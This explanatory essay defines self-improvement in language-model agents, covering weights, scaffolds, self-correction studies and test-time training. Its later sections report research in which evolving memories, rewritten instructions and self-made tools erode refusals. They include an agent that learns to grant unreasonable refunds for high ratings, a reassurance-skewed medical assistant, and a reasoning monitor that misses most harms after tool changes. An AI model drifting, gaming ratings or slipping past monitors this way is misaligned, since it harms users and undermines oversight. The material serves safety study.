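# What counts as self-improvement in systems built from language models, and why the definition matters for safety

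## The parts of a language-model system and the history of the idea

In artificial intelligence, self-improvement means that an AI system helps make itself better at its work. Researchers, companies and lawmakers apply the word to things as different as a chatbot that corrects its own draft, a model that trains on problems it has solved, a program that edits its own code, and an AI system that designs its replacement. People were speculating about machines that design better machines by 1965, long before large language models existed. These models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

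Researchers do not agree on a definition of self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and finds many labels (self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-evolve) that hide large differences in ambition and risk. It defines self-improvement broadly, as a system taking part in producing a better version of itself or of its outputs, where some evaluator determines what "better" means. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and requires a durable change to the system's own components. A company or legislature that wants a rule to take effect when AI systems start improving themselves has to decide which definition it means, and to do that it needs names for the parts of the system.

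### How a coding agent fixes a bug

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair an online shop that charges sales tax twice on some orders. The agent uses a language model, which calculates output text from input text using billions of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs the model on enormous quantities of text, compares its predictions with the words that follow, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. Later rounds of training reward the model for helpful answers or for solutions that work. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, even while the agent repairs the shop.

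The model only produces text, so a second program, made of ordinary code, has to do things like open files for it. This control code first assembles a prompt, which is the text that the model receives. The prompt contains standing instructions ("run the tests before you finish"), the programmer's complaint, and a list of tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The model outputs a request to read the file that computes the tax. The control code reads the file, adds its contents to the prompt and calls the model again. When the model outputs an edit, the control code applies it, runs the shop's tests and passes any error messages back to the model. This repeats until the tests pass or the agent reaches its limit on attempts. The agent may then write a line such as "the tax is computed in two places" into a file of notes, which serves as its memory. The control code adds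 that line to the prompt when a later task begins.

Prompts, tools, memory and control code make up the scaffold, which many engineers now call the harness. The scaffold turns a model into an agent. Chen and colleagues count a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once on its own. They also point out that both people and the agent itself can inspect and edit the scaffold. A coding agent, for example, can use its file-editing tools on its own control code, which is a set of files.

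The shop's tests are the evaluator, the mechanism that assesses the quality of a candidate repair. A proof checker, a trained model that grades answers, or a person can also be an evaluator. Chen and colleagues reserve "verifier" for evaluators with a guarantee of soundness and "judge" for trained or prompted models that grade without one. The shop's test suite fits neither term exactly, because it runs mechanically but covers only the orders that somebody thought to test. If nobody wrote a test for an ordinary taxed order, a patch that stops charging tax altogether will pass.

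### Weights, scaffold and working state in symbols

Ren and colleagues write the agent at time t as a pair:

A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t)

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights and Σ (sigma) for the scaffold. The scaffold has four components, Σ_t = (p_t, m_t, T_t, g_t). These are the prompts and standing instructions (p), the memory and its rules for storing and retrieving (m), the tools (T), and the remaining control logic, such as scheduling and safety limits (g).

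The agent also has a temporary working state, X_t, while it works. For the coding agent, this holds the files it has read so far, the patches that failed, the current plan, and the intermediate results kept from the model's calculation. X can strongly influence the next action, but the agent normally discards it when the task is over, so Ren and colleagues do not count it as part of the agent. They describe behaviour as a policy, π_{θ,Σ}(a | X), which is the probability that an agent with weights θ and scaffold Σ takes action a when its working state is X. Two copies of the coding agent will act differently if only one of them has read the tax file, but if neither has stored anything, they will be the same agent again when they start a new task.

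A sentence can move from one side of this boundary to the other. "The tax is computed in two places" belongs to X while the model is using it to repair the shop, and to m as soon as the scaffold stores it for later. The words stay the same, and the difference is whether the control code will bring them back.

Improvement then becomes a step from one pair to the next:

A_{t+1} = U(A_{1:t}, E(π_{θ_t,Σ_t}; Σ_t, C_t))

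In the formula, C is the set of tasks that the agent faces. E is a run in which the agent works on those tasks or reviews its own scaffold, producing a signal such as a record of attempts, test results, a critique or a proposed edit. U is the update rule, which uses the signal and the agent's history so far (A_{1:t}) to produce the next version of the agent. Ren and colleagues divide updates into those that change only the weights, so that Σ_{t+1} = Σ_t, and those that change only the scaffold, so that θ_{t+1} = θ_t. For example, an engineer could train the model on the coding agent's successful repairs, which changes θ, or the agent could add "look for duplicate functions before editing" to its own instructions, which changes p and therefore Σ.

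The evaluator has no letter in this scheme. Ren and colleagues treat it as one of several things that may help produce the signal. Chen and colleagues give it a separate category because, they argue, every improvement loop depends on the reliability of its signal. The separate category seems better for questions of safety, since an agent whose evaluator accepts the tax-free patch will keep "improving" in the wrong direction no matter which part of the agent changes.

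### From Good's argument to "seed AI"

Histories of the idea usually start with the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He also concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition, as the one in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* does. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge included it when he quoted Good in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

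Good's definition implies almost directly that the machine could design a better one, because a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines. An intelligence explosion further requires each new machine to find another worthwhile improvement within its reach, which the definition does not guarantee. The argument does not require a machine that alters itself, since Good's machine designs another machine.

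Ren and colleagues trace the idea of a program that changes itself in part to John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing automata, which dates from the late 1940s and was published in 1966. Von Neumann separated the mechanism that builds from the description it follows, which a machine can copy and vary. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program that stored its own problem-solving rules of thumb as code and could rewrite and test them. As Jürgen Schmidhuber objected in 1987, EURISKO depended heavily on its user to evaluate the changes by interpreting the results and weeding out the rules that led nowhere.

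Schmidhuber's objection came in his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, which proposed to turn a learning method on itself. Genetic programming breeds programs: it makes variants of existing ones, tests them and keeps the better ones. Schmidhuber's plan was to breed the breeding procedure in the same way, then the procedure that breeds the procedure, and so on upwards. In a set of slides, Schmidhuber (2017) called the thesis the first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI and described Good's remarks as informal. "Design" is the right word for it. The small self-extending language that he built for the thesis produced no concrete case of self-reference, and he thought the computers of the day clearly too weak to make one likely. (He is also one of the authors of the survey by Ren and colleagues, whose history gives his work a good deal of room.)

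He later applied the idea to neural networks. In an ordinary network, a fixed algorithm written by the programmer computes every change to the weights. Schmidhuber's *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* describes a network that can observe and modify its own weights, and so can in principle run and improve its own learning algorithm. His Gödel machine of 2003 is again a program that rewrites its own code, but only when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement.

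The term "seed AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who worked at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In September 1998 Yudkowsky (1998) announced on a mailing list a half-finished text called *Coding a Transhuman AI*, with "The Art of Seed AIs" among its alternative titles. He then called the process "self-enhancement". A year later Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have coined "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture. Such an AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build something like nanotechnology. By May 2000 Yudkowsky (2000) was advertising a new version of the text as a guide to building a "self-improving or 'seed' AI".

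The earliest use of the full phrase "recursive self-improvement" found in Yudkowsky's own texts is in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), dated 15 June 2001. Its glossary defines a seed AI as "An AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement," so he evidently distinguished between the last two. The full phrase may be slightly older, because the glossary entry refers readers to another of his texts from the same year, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. Elsewhere in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he wrote "recursive self-enhancement".

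That book was about safety, and in it Yudkowsky told designers to assume that the AI would rapidly change its own architecture without human input, so its good will towards people had to survive drastic rewriting. One precaution he listed was a "controlled ascent" feature, which would save the program's state and halt it if improvement suddenly sped up.

In a reply to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, Yudkowsky (2002) distinguished weak self-improvement from strong. One of his examples of the weak kind was human culture, in which accumulated knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get while human brains stay much the same. In the strong kind, whatever does the improving also improves. He also distinguished a mind that modifies its "cognitive content" from one that modifies its source code, which is about as close as these early texts come to dividing the system into parts. *From Seed AI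 to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), a review of the literature, still covers software that gets better at improving itself.

### One program or several parts

In the seed AI of 1999, the source code was the mind, so a program that understood its code understood how it thought, and could change how it thought by rewriting that code. The coding agent can easily read its scaffold, but most of its skill lies in the weights, which contain no lines that a programmer or an agent could read and correct. If a user told the agent to rewrite its own source code, it would change Σ and leave θ unchanged. Changing θ normally takes a separate training program, data and a good deal of computing power.

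The parts can also change independently, which the older picture did not allow for. An engineer can put new weights into an old scaffold in an afternoon. Two companies can run the same weights inside different scaffolds. Developers can make a test suite stricter without changing the agent. Ren and colleagues add a reason why changing the scaffold has become so popular. Earlier systems had to search vast spaces of low-level code or raw weights, whereas a language model can propose a change in plain words. Saying that such a system "improved itself" therefore doesn't specify which part changed, what made the change or what judged it.

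People now use the word for at least these six cases:

1. An agent drafts an answer, criticises the draft and writes a better one, and keeps nothing afterwards.
2. An agent saves a note, and its scaffold brings the note back in later tasks.
3. A stronger model tunes an agent's prompt until the agent scores higher.
4. A model attempts many problems, a checker throws out the wrong answers, and training on the rest changes the model's weights.
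5. An agent rewrites the code of its own scaffold and runs on the new version from then on.
6. A company's model writes most of the code for the company's next model.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, comes close to the sixth. Chen and colleagues cite its report that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. That figure covers the company's merged code in general, not just the code for its next model. People also still largely chose which research problems to pursue. AI companies often use "recursive self-improvement" for a further step, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor.

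## Revising an answer and changing the system

The first of the six cases differs from the rest because the agent itself does not change. It drafts an answer, criticises it and writes a better one, but its weights and scaffold stay the same. Whether this counts as self-improvement depends on whether the definition includes a persistence condition, which requires a change to the weights or scaffold that still affects behaviour in later tasks. A revision without such a lasting change is within-task refinement.

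A simple way to tell a revised answer from a changed system is to start two fresh copies of the agent on a new task, one with the supposed change and one without it. If they behave alike over enough runs to account for chance variation in the model's output, no change has lasted.

### Two definitions and one agent

Ren and colleagues impose the persistence condition, counting only lasting changes to the weights θ or the scaffold Σ, though the agent may undo them later. Chen and colleagues don't impose it, since they also count better outputs, but they do rank methods by persistence. Revised outputs last only until the episode ends, weights adapted during use last for a session, and changes to the scaffold accumulate indefinitely.

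Suppose the coding agent gets the sales-tax bug on Monday. Its first patch passes 18 of the shop's 20 tests. The model reads the two failures, finds a second function that adds tax, and writes a patch that passes all 20. The control code then clears the working state. On Tuesday the shop reports a similar bug in its delivery charges. The agent again misses a duplicate function, so its first patch passes only 18 tests.

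The agent improved itself on Monday under Chen and colleagues' definition, since it produced a better version of its own output and the test suite confirmed it, but not under Ren and colleagues' definition, because θ and Σ were the same on Tuesday as on Monday. The control code could instead save the line "look for a second function that computes the same charge" on Monday evening and load it on Tuesday. If Tuesday's first patch then passes all 20 tests because of that line, the agent has improved itself under both definitions.

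The broad definition groups together methods that engineers often build from the same parts. For example, a score used to pick the best of several drafts can also be used to select training data. The definition also counts improvements in the answer the user receives. But it includes almost everything. Many models now revise in the middle of a single answer, and *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that even models without special training in reasoning could recover from errors planted in their reasoning. A law that applied to self-improvement in this sense would cover practically every chatbot on the market.

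The narrow definition suits safety rules better because it identifies the cases in which the system in use comes to differ from the system that somebody tested. It has two drawbacks. It excludes gains that occur only while the agent works, however large, and it depends heavily on what counts as a "task", because the agent discards its working state X when a task ends. Ren and colleagues do not follow their own usage strictly either, since their history of the field describes revising plans and prompts on the fly as "short-horizon self-improvement".

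### Generate, criticise, revise

The standard version of the loop comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. One model M does all the work, under three different prompts. It writes a first output y₀ for the input x, then feedback f on that output, then a new output that takes the feedback into account:

y₀ = M(p_generate, x)

f_t = M(p_feedback, x, y_t)

y_{t+1} = M(p_refine, x, y₀, f₀, …, y_t, f_t)

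In one example, the task is to write a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N. The first draft adds them one at a time. The model's feedback is that this is slow and that the formula N(N+1)/2 gives the same result, so the second draft uses the formula. The loop stops when the model finds nothing more to fix or after a set number of rounds, at most four in these experiments. The model and the three prompts stay fixed throughout, and the drafts and the feedback belong to X.

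The gains from revision were large for style and tiny for mathematics. Revision raised GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies from 25.4% to 74.6%, although the judge was also GPT-4. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues traced the difference to the feedback step, because ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics answers was that everything looked good. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, the gain exceeded five percentage points.

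*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory. After a failed attempt, a model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, the control code stores it, and the agent starts the same task again with the reflection in its prompt. The memory usually holds only the last one to three reflections. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores described in text, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated attempts. A crude rule triggered reflection there when the agent had repeated an action more than three times with the same response, or had taken more than 30 actions. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, however, the agent learned from the test environment after each attempt whether its answer was correct, so its apparent self-correction depended partly on outside feedback.

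### Whether models can find their own mistakes

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined that dependence in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They began by asking why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct one in the first place. They had models answer a question, review the answer, and use the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, they stopped the process once the model's answer was correct, so the model couldn't replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the other, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

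Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the answer key, its accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without the key, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two, a net loss of 13 answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in the first round, apparently because the request for a review pushed the model towards another plausible option. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

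Two other comparisons by Huang and colleagues help in judging such claims. Self-Refine had reported that revision raised scores from 44% to 67% on a task where a sentence had to include a long list of concepts. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% without revision, and revising lowered the score to 75.1%. They also compared debate among copies of a model with a majority vote over the same number of responses. With nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote among independent answers scored 88.2%.

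Newer models have produced different, though uneven, results. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models 1,000 hard problems, from bar-exam essays to mathematics, and passed an answer only if it satisfied every item on a checklist of about ten. Over five rounds without help, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5 from 27.5% to 29.1%. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 20.8% alone, but to 98.4% when the researchers told it which items it had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when they gave it the whole checklist without saying which items it had missed. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can make corrections but struggle to find what needs correcting. Some of the gap, however, must arise because a checklist also reveals what the examiner wants, which even a careful writer could not always guess.

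Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found much larger gains on a different kind of problem, logic puzzles in which the model has to assign true or false to variables so that a formula comes out true. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6% correct after revising its answers without outside feedback, and across five models revision changed at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong. On a multiple-choice reasoning test, the same model changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. In the word game Codenames, it changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from criticism and how much from a second try.

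Other results fit the same pattern. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports gains from self-correction both with and without outside resources, but the gains were more consistent with them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, perhaps because the errors the stronger model still made were harder to correct.

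The most impressive example of unaided revision is in mathematical proof. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had a model write a proof, review and extend it, and then check it under a separate prompt to report problems without fixing them. The model revised the proof in response to the report, and the loop accepted a proof only when it passed the check five times. The model had no web search, code or other tools. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, this loop solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When the same models picked the best of 32 separate attempts, they scored between 21% and 38%. One reason for the difference is that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its allowance of reasoning text on the first attempt, and the second step gave it room to continue. *An Open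 Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that a system with the same division into generator, verifier and reviser had moved on from Olympiad problems to research mathematics.

Huang and Yang call one step of their loop "Self-improvement", but the label is wrong under the narrow definition because the weights and the scaffold are the same after the sixth problem as before the first. The gain is still far bigger than most saved notes could bring, and a developer who measured only the model's first drafts would badly underestimate what the system can do. Within-task refinement is therefore a reason to test a system with the loop running, even where it doesn't call for a repeat test.

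### Weights that reset, summaries and saved notes

Changes to a model's weights can be temporary, as they are in test-time training. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) defines this as temporarily updating a model's parameters while it is in use. The paper tests the method on ARC, a collection of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. For each puzzle, the method hides one of the example pairs, trains the model to predict it from the others, and repeats this with rotated and recoloured copies. The training adjusts a small set of extra weights used only for that puzzle. On 80 puzzles, accuracy rose from about 5% to 29%. Training separate weights for each puzzle also worked better than sharing one set among all of them.

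*Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs no examples from the user. Before answering a problem, the model invents five similar ones, writes solutions to them, and trains a fresh set of extra weights on the results. Average accuracy in mathematics rose by about six to seven points across six small models. The next question starts from the original model, so under the persistence condition the extra weights are part of X. The method is therefore within-task refinement, although it resembles self-improvement in that the model produces its own training data and changes its own weights. Chen and colleagues place test-time training on the boundary between their categories.

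A small edit can turn test-time training from a way of revising an answer into a way of changing the system. Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, restored the original weights after every test item, but noted that one could let the changes accumulate instead. This would only require removing the reset, and the training procedure would stay the same. The designer also chooses how long a temporary change lasts. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), the reset comes after each document, which can be long.

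*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works on a single task for much longer. It trains an open model on one unsolved problem for 50 steps, with 512 attempts at each step, for about $500. The method improved the best known bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős and found a program for graphics chips that ran up to twice as fast as the previous best. The researchers wanted the solution, and the trained model was only a means to it. If they discard the trained weights, the run makes no lasting change to the system. Within the run, though, every attempt at step 40 comes from a model that the previous 39 steps have changed. Whether the method changes the system or only revises an answer therefore depends on whether the task is one attempt or the whole problem.

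Reflexion raises the same difficulty, though it stores text instead of changing weights. Its reflections carry over from one attempt to the next, but they concern a single task, and Chen and colleagues group it with Self-Refine as a way of refining outputs. A note that the scaffold stores for other tasks is easier to classify. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that fails three times at a programming problem, realizes it keeps forgetting about empty lists, and stores the general lesson "always check for empty inputs". The agent has changed, because its memory is part of its scaffold. It has improved only if the lesson is right, since a false lesson would stay in memory just as long.

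The hardest case is a summary that the model writes of an agent's own record. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the control code of a long-running agent may replace the older part of the record with such a summary. Suppose the coding agent spends a week moving the shop to a new payment company. On Monday it writes "the refund tests are unreliable, ignore failures there", and it copies that line into each new summary. On Friday it ignores a real failure because of that line, although nobody has changed the model's weights and the agent has stored nothing for future tasks.

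Ren and colleagues say that an agent typically discards X when it reaches an immediate goal or crosses the boundary of a task. In a short job both happen at once, but in the week-long move the agent reaches a dozen immediate goals a day and crosses no task boundary until Friday. If the whole week is one task, the summary is working state, but if each goal is a task, the summary works as memory and the change has lasted. The second reading seems better for safety, because otherwise an operator could make every change count as temporary by describing the job broadly enough. For example, an agent told to "keep the shop running" would never finish its task, so no change to it would count as lasting, whatever its summaries contained.

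### When to test again

Suppose a company tests an agent in January and lets it save notes. By June the agent has saved 400 of them, so strictly speaking the company is running a system it has never tested. Most of the notes will be minor, such as "the customer prefers short replies", so it would be unreasonable to retest after every one. The company still needs to retest sometimes, because notes can add up to a large change even if no single note looks important.

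A workable rule for retesting probably has to consider both the kind of change and the amount. New weights are a strong reason to retest at once. *SafeAnchor* (2026) cites findings that even harmless-looking training can weaken a model's safe behaviour, and argues that the damage compounds over repeated rounds. For changes to notes and instructions, a company could retest after a fixed number of changes or a fixed period, whichever came first. It would also have to test the agent with its accumulated memory loaded, since a clean copy would only repeat January's result. If each customer's copy keeps its own notes, each copy is a different system, and the company can test only a sample of them.

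Within-task refinement can cause lasting harm even though the agent resets afterward. Chen and colleagues argue that a mistake made during a task disappears and developers can roll back a bad weight update, but a corrupted skill in a shared library spreads. That is a fair description of the system, but resetting an agent does not restore a database it deleted. Temporary changes can also make a model less safe before the reset. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found that brief training on only the user's request raised the share of harmful requests that models answered at least once in ten tries from 4% to 17% on average, although the largest models barely changed.

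A reset ensures that a fault in the agent lasts no longer than the task. This is a strong safeguard for a five-minute job, but a week-long job allows a week of actions by an agent whose working state has moved far from where it began. A test that starts with an empty working state and ends within the hour gives little evidence about the agent's behaviour on the fifth day, even if θ and Σ have not changed. Developers would have to test agents late in long runs, with the summaries and failed attempts of the previous days still in place.

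Clearing X also does not remove everything the agent has written. If the agent leaves a comment in the shop's code, such as "the refund tests are unreliable", the next fresh copy will read it when it opens the file. The comment is part of the shop's code, not the weights or the scaffold, but it can steer the next copy just as a saved note would. An operator who relies on resets therefore needs to check the files the agent leaves behind as well as its memory.

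## What can be changed: prompts, memory, tools, code and weights

A lasting change alters either the model's weights or the scaffold, which consists of the prompts, memory, tools and control code. Many engineers regard scaffold changes as safer because a person can read and reverse them. Ren and colleagues, for example, describe them as typically faster and "more easily reversible" than changes to the model. But bad scaffold changes could still happen often, even if they are easier to find and undo.

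In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) give the broadest evidence on what goes wrong. They use "misevolution" for self-improvement that unintentionally drifts off course and does harm. They took existing self-improving systems, let them improve on ordinary work such as coding, and compared how the old and new versions handled harmful requests. They made this comparison for changes to weights, memory and workflow (the order of steps set in the control code), and ran a different kind of test on tools. The systems got better at most of their ordinary tasks. For instance, one coding agent with a memory solved 60% of 50 real software problems, up from 46%.

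### Prompts

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that improves prompts by having a language model write down what went wrong. An engineer supplies a system with short starting prompts, a set of practice tasks, a way of scoring results and a limit on the number of runs. Each round then has three steps:

1. GEPA picks one of the versions it has so far and runs it on a few practice tasks, keeping the full record of the model's reasoning, tool calls and error messages.
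2. A language model reads the record, the scores and the current prompt, looks for the instructions behind the failures, and writes a new prompt.
3. GEPA runs the new version on the same few tasks. If the score has gone up, the version joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a second set of tasks reserved for comparing versions.

Once GEPA has used up its runs, it returns the version with the best average on the second set.

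GEPA keeps every version of a prompt that has the top score on at least one task, then drops any that another version matches or beats on every task. It picks the next version to revise at random from the rest, with odds proportional to the number of tasks each one leads. It does this because always revising the version with the best overall score tends to refine one approach until the budget runs out. On four tests with the small model Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best overall version.

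Across six tests, GEPA's prompts raised the average score of Qwen3 8B from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning, which adjusted the same model's weights, reached 48.9 and took 24,000 runs, compared with an average of about 3,900 for GEPA. Reinforcement learning scored higher on one test, competition mathematics, by 38 to 32. The prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also raised the average score of a different model, GPT-4.1 Mini, by nine points.

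The new prompts are written in plain English. In a system that answers questions by searching for documents twice, the instruction for the second search grew from one line to a page of advice, such as searching for the population of the whole Madeira archipelago when the first document covers only one parish. A person can read the new prompt in a few minutes and restore the old line in seconds.

However, it is hard to predict a prompt's effect by reading it. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, searching for additions that would lower the score without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt mixed trivia into the original instruction: honey never spoils, the Nile is over 6,650 kilometres long, dolphins sleep with one eye open. A reviewer would probably find this prompt odd but approve it, yet it lowered GPT-5 Mini's score on competition problems from 76% to 10%, mostly because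 the model ended its answers with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

GEPA's tests included a privacy task, on which Qwen3 8B's score rose from 80.8 to 91.9. GEPA was optimising that score, so the gain is not evidence about behaviour that wasn't scored. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) looked at such behaviour, using a simulated personal assistant with 89 files about a fictional user, including emails, finances and health records. The agent first did ordinary tasks, received feedback and could rewrite one part of its scaffold. The researchers then froze it and gave both it and a copy that had never changed the same further tasks, each of which could be completed safely.

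Das and colleagues found that when the agents could rewrite their standing instructions, 39% of the later tests ended in a safety failure. The usual cause was a rule containing "always" or "all future" that an agent had learned in one task and that then took priority over its original safety instructions. The percentage is much higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers had searched for tests that the changed agent failed and the unchanged copy passed.

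### Memory

The coding agent's memory held one line about sales tax. Agents in longer use store many entries, and their control code has to choose which ones to load. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, set out the general scheme. After each task, the agent condenses what it did and how it went into a short entry E, and adds the entry to its memory M = {E₁, …, Eₙ}. When a new task x arrives, the control code retrieves the most relevant entries, M(x), and the model produces its output y from both:

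y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

The weights θ stay fixed, so any change in behaviour has to come from the entries.

Zhao and colleagues let agents built on seven models fill their memories from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful tasks. The agents retrieved three memory entries at a time. The share of harmful tasks they carried out rose for every model on all three tests. On BrowserART, a set of harmful requests for web-browsing agents, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the memory kept growing during use, the rates rose early and never returned to their starting level.

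A longer prompt can by itself make a model behave worse, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the memory entries with padding of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful tasks with a growing memory and 38% with the padding. The content of the entries caused the difference, although each entry was harmless.

The researchers attribute the decline in safety to the memory entries all describing how to get something done. A memory filled from household chores may record how to light a flame, or that one opens a cupboard before putting something in it. It contains no example of a task the agent should have refused, because the agent was never given one. When the researchers examined the cases that had flipped from safe to unsafe, they attributed most of them to such procedures. In the household tests, though, between 18% and 39% of the flipped cases occurred because the entries had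 taught the agent the right format for its commands, so it could now complete tasks at which it used to fail. That part of the decline is hard to separate from the agent becoming more capable.

Shao and colleagues found a much steeper fall in refusals. Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open coding model, at first refused 99.4% of 160 requests to write malware. After Shao and colleagues added to its prompt the strategies that its agent had drawn from three rounds of fixing ordinary software bugs, refusals fell to 54.4%, and the share of successful malware requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The second prompt also encouraged the model to use its earlier successes to complete the current task. Shao and colleagues report no control like the padding, so some of the fall may be due to that encouragement.

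Memory can also lead to reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure. Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models records of past cases in which customer ratings favoured the wrong action. One medical assistant, whose records showed high ratings for reassurance, advised a user with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. On average, 71.8% of the answers were unsafe, compared with none when the models had no records. The researchers wrote the records themselves, so the figure measures how models respond to a skewed memory, not how often memories become skewed.

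A skewed memory developed in a live simulation with a customer-service agent. The agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating for it. By round 60 its unsafe answers had increased sharply, because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings.

This case also supports the common view of the scaffold. The researchers found the refund that caused the problem in the agent's logs, and an operator who found it could have deleted that one entry. Less precise remedies worked only partly. Telling the coding agent that its memories were "for reference only" raised its refusals from 54.4% to 66.9% without reducing its ability to fix bugs. Zhao and colleagues stored examples of refusals alongside the successes, which kept the rate of harmful actions down but also made the agent fail more harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often.

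### Tools

Agents can also store procedures as programs. The best-known early example is Voyager, an agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023 to play the video game Minecraft. A language model proposed the next goal, wrote a short program to reach it, and revised the program using the game's error messages. When the model judged that the program had worked, Voyager saved it in a library with a description of what it did, so that later programs could call it. Voyager could do more as the library grew, without any change to the model's weights.

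A stored program can still run when no one remembers the conditions it was written for. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) notes that turning an experience into a skill can remove the context and restrictions under which the agent learned it. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer records, using a fixed list that included names and phone numbers. When the agent later used the tool on medical records, it left in ages and postcodes that could identify the patients.

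Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacks a harmless archive and may save a tool for doing so. The second archive may contain a file whose path points outside the chosen folder, so careless unpacking could overwrite a system file. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. (The paper's introduction gives "over 76%", but that is the result for the worst model, GPT-4o.) In just over half of the unsafe cases, the tool had the flaw. In the others, the tool was sound but the agent left out a necessary check. The result shows that self-made tools are often insecure. It does not show whether keeping them makes an agent less safe, because they did not compare these agents with ones that write a new tool every time.

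An agent can also pick up tools from the internet. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in popular software projects, then asked six models to turn them into tools. The most careful model refused only 7.3% of the time, partly because the instructions told it to rely mainly on each project's readme file and use the code only for reference. The same model refused 69% of the time when it was also told to assess the project's safety first.

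Tools are easier to check than vague notes, because a programmer can read the code, run it on awkward cases and scan it for known flaws. But the agent later calls the tool by name without looking at the code, so its reasoning can look harmless even when the tool is unsafe. In Das and colleagues' simulation, one agent had rewritten a tool so that it removed private details only if the caller asked it to. A monitor that read the reasoning of one model's agents stopped 90% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to instructions and 89% of those that followed changes to memory, but only 55% of those that followed changes to tools.

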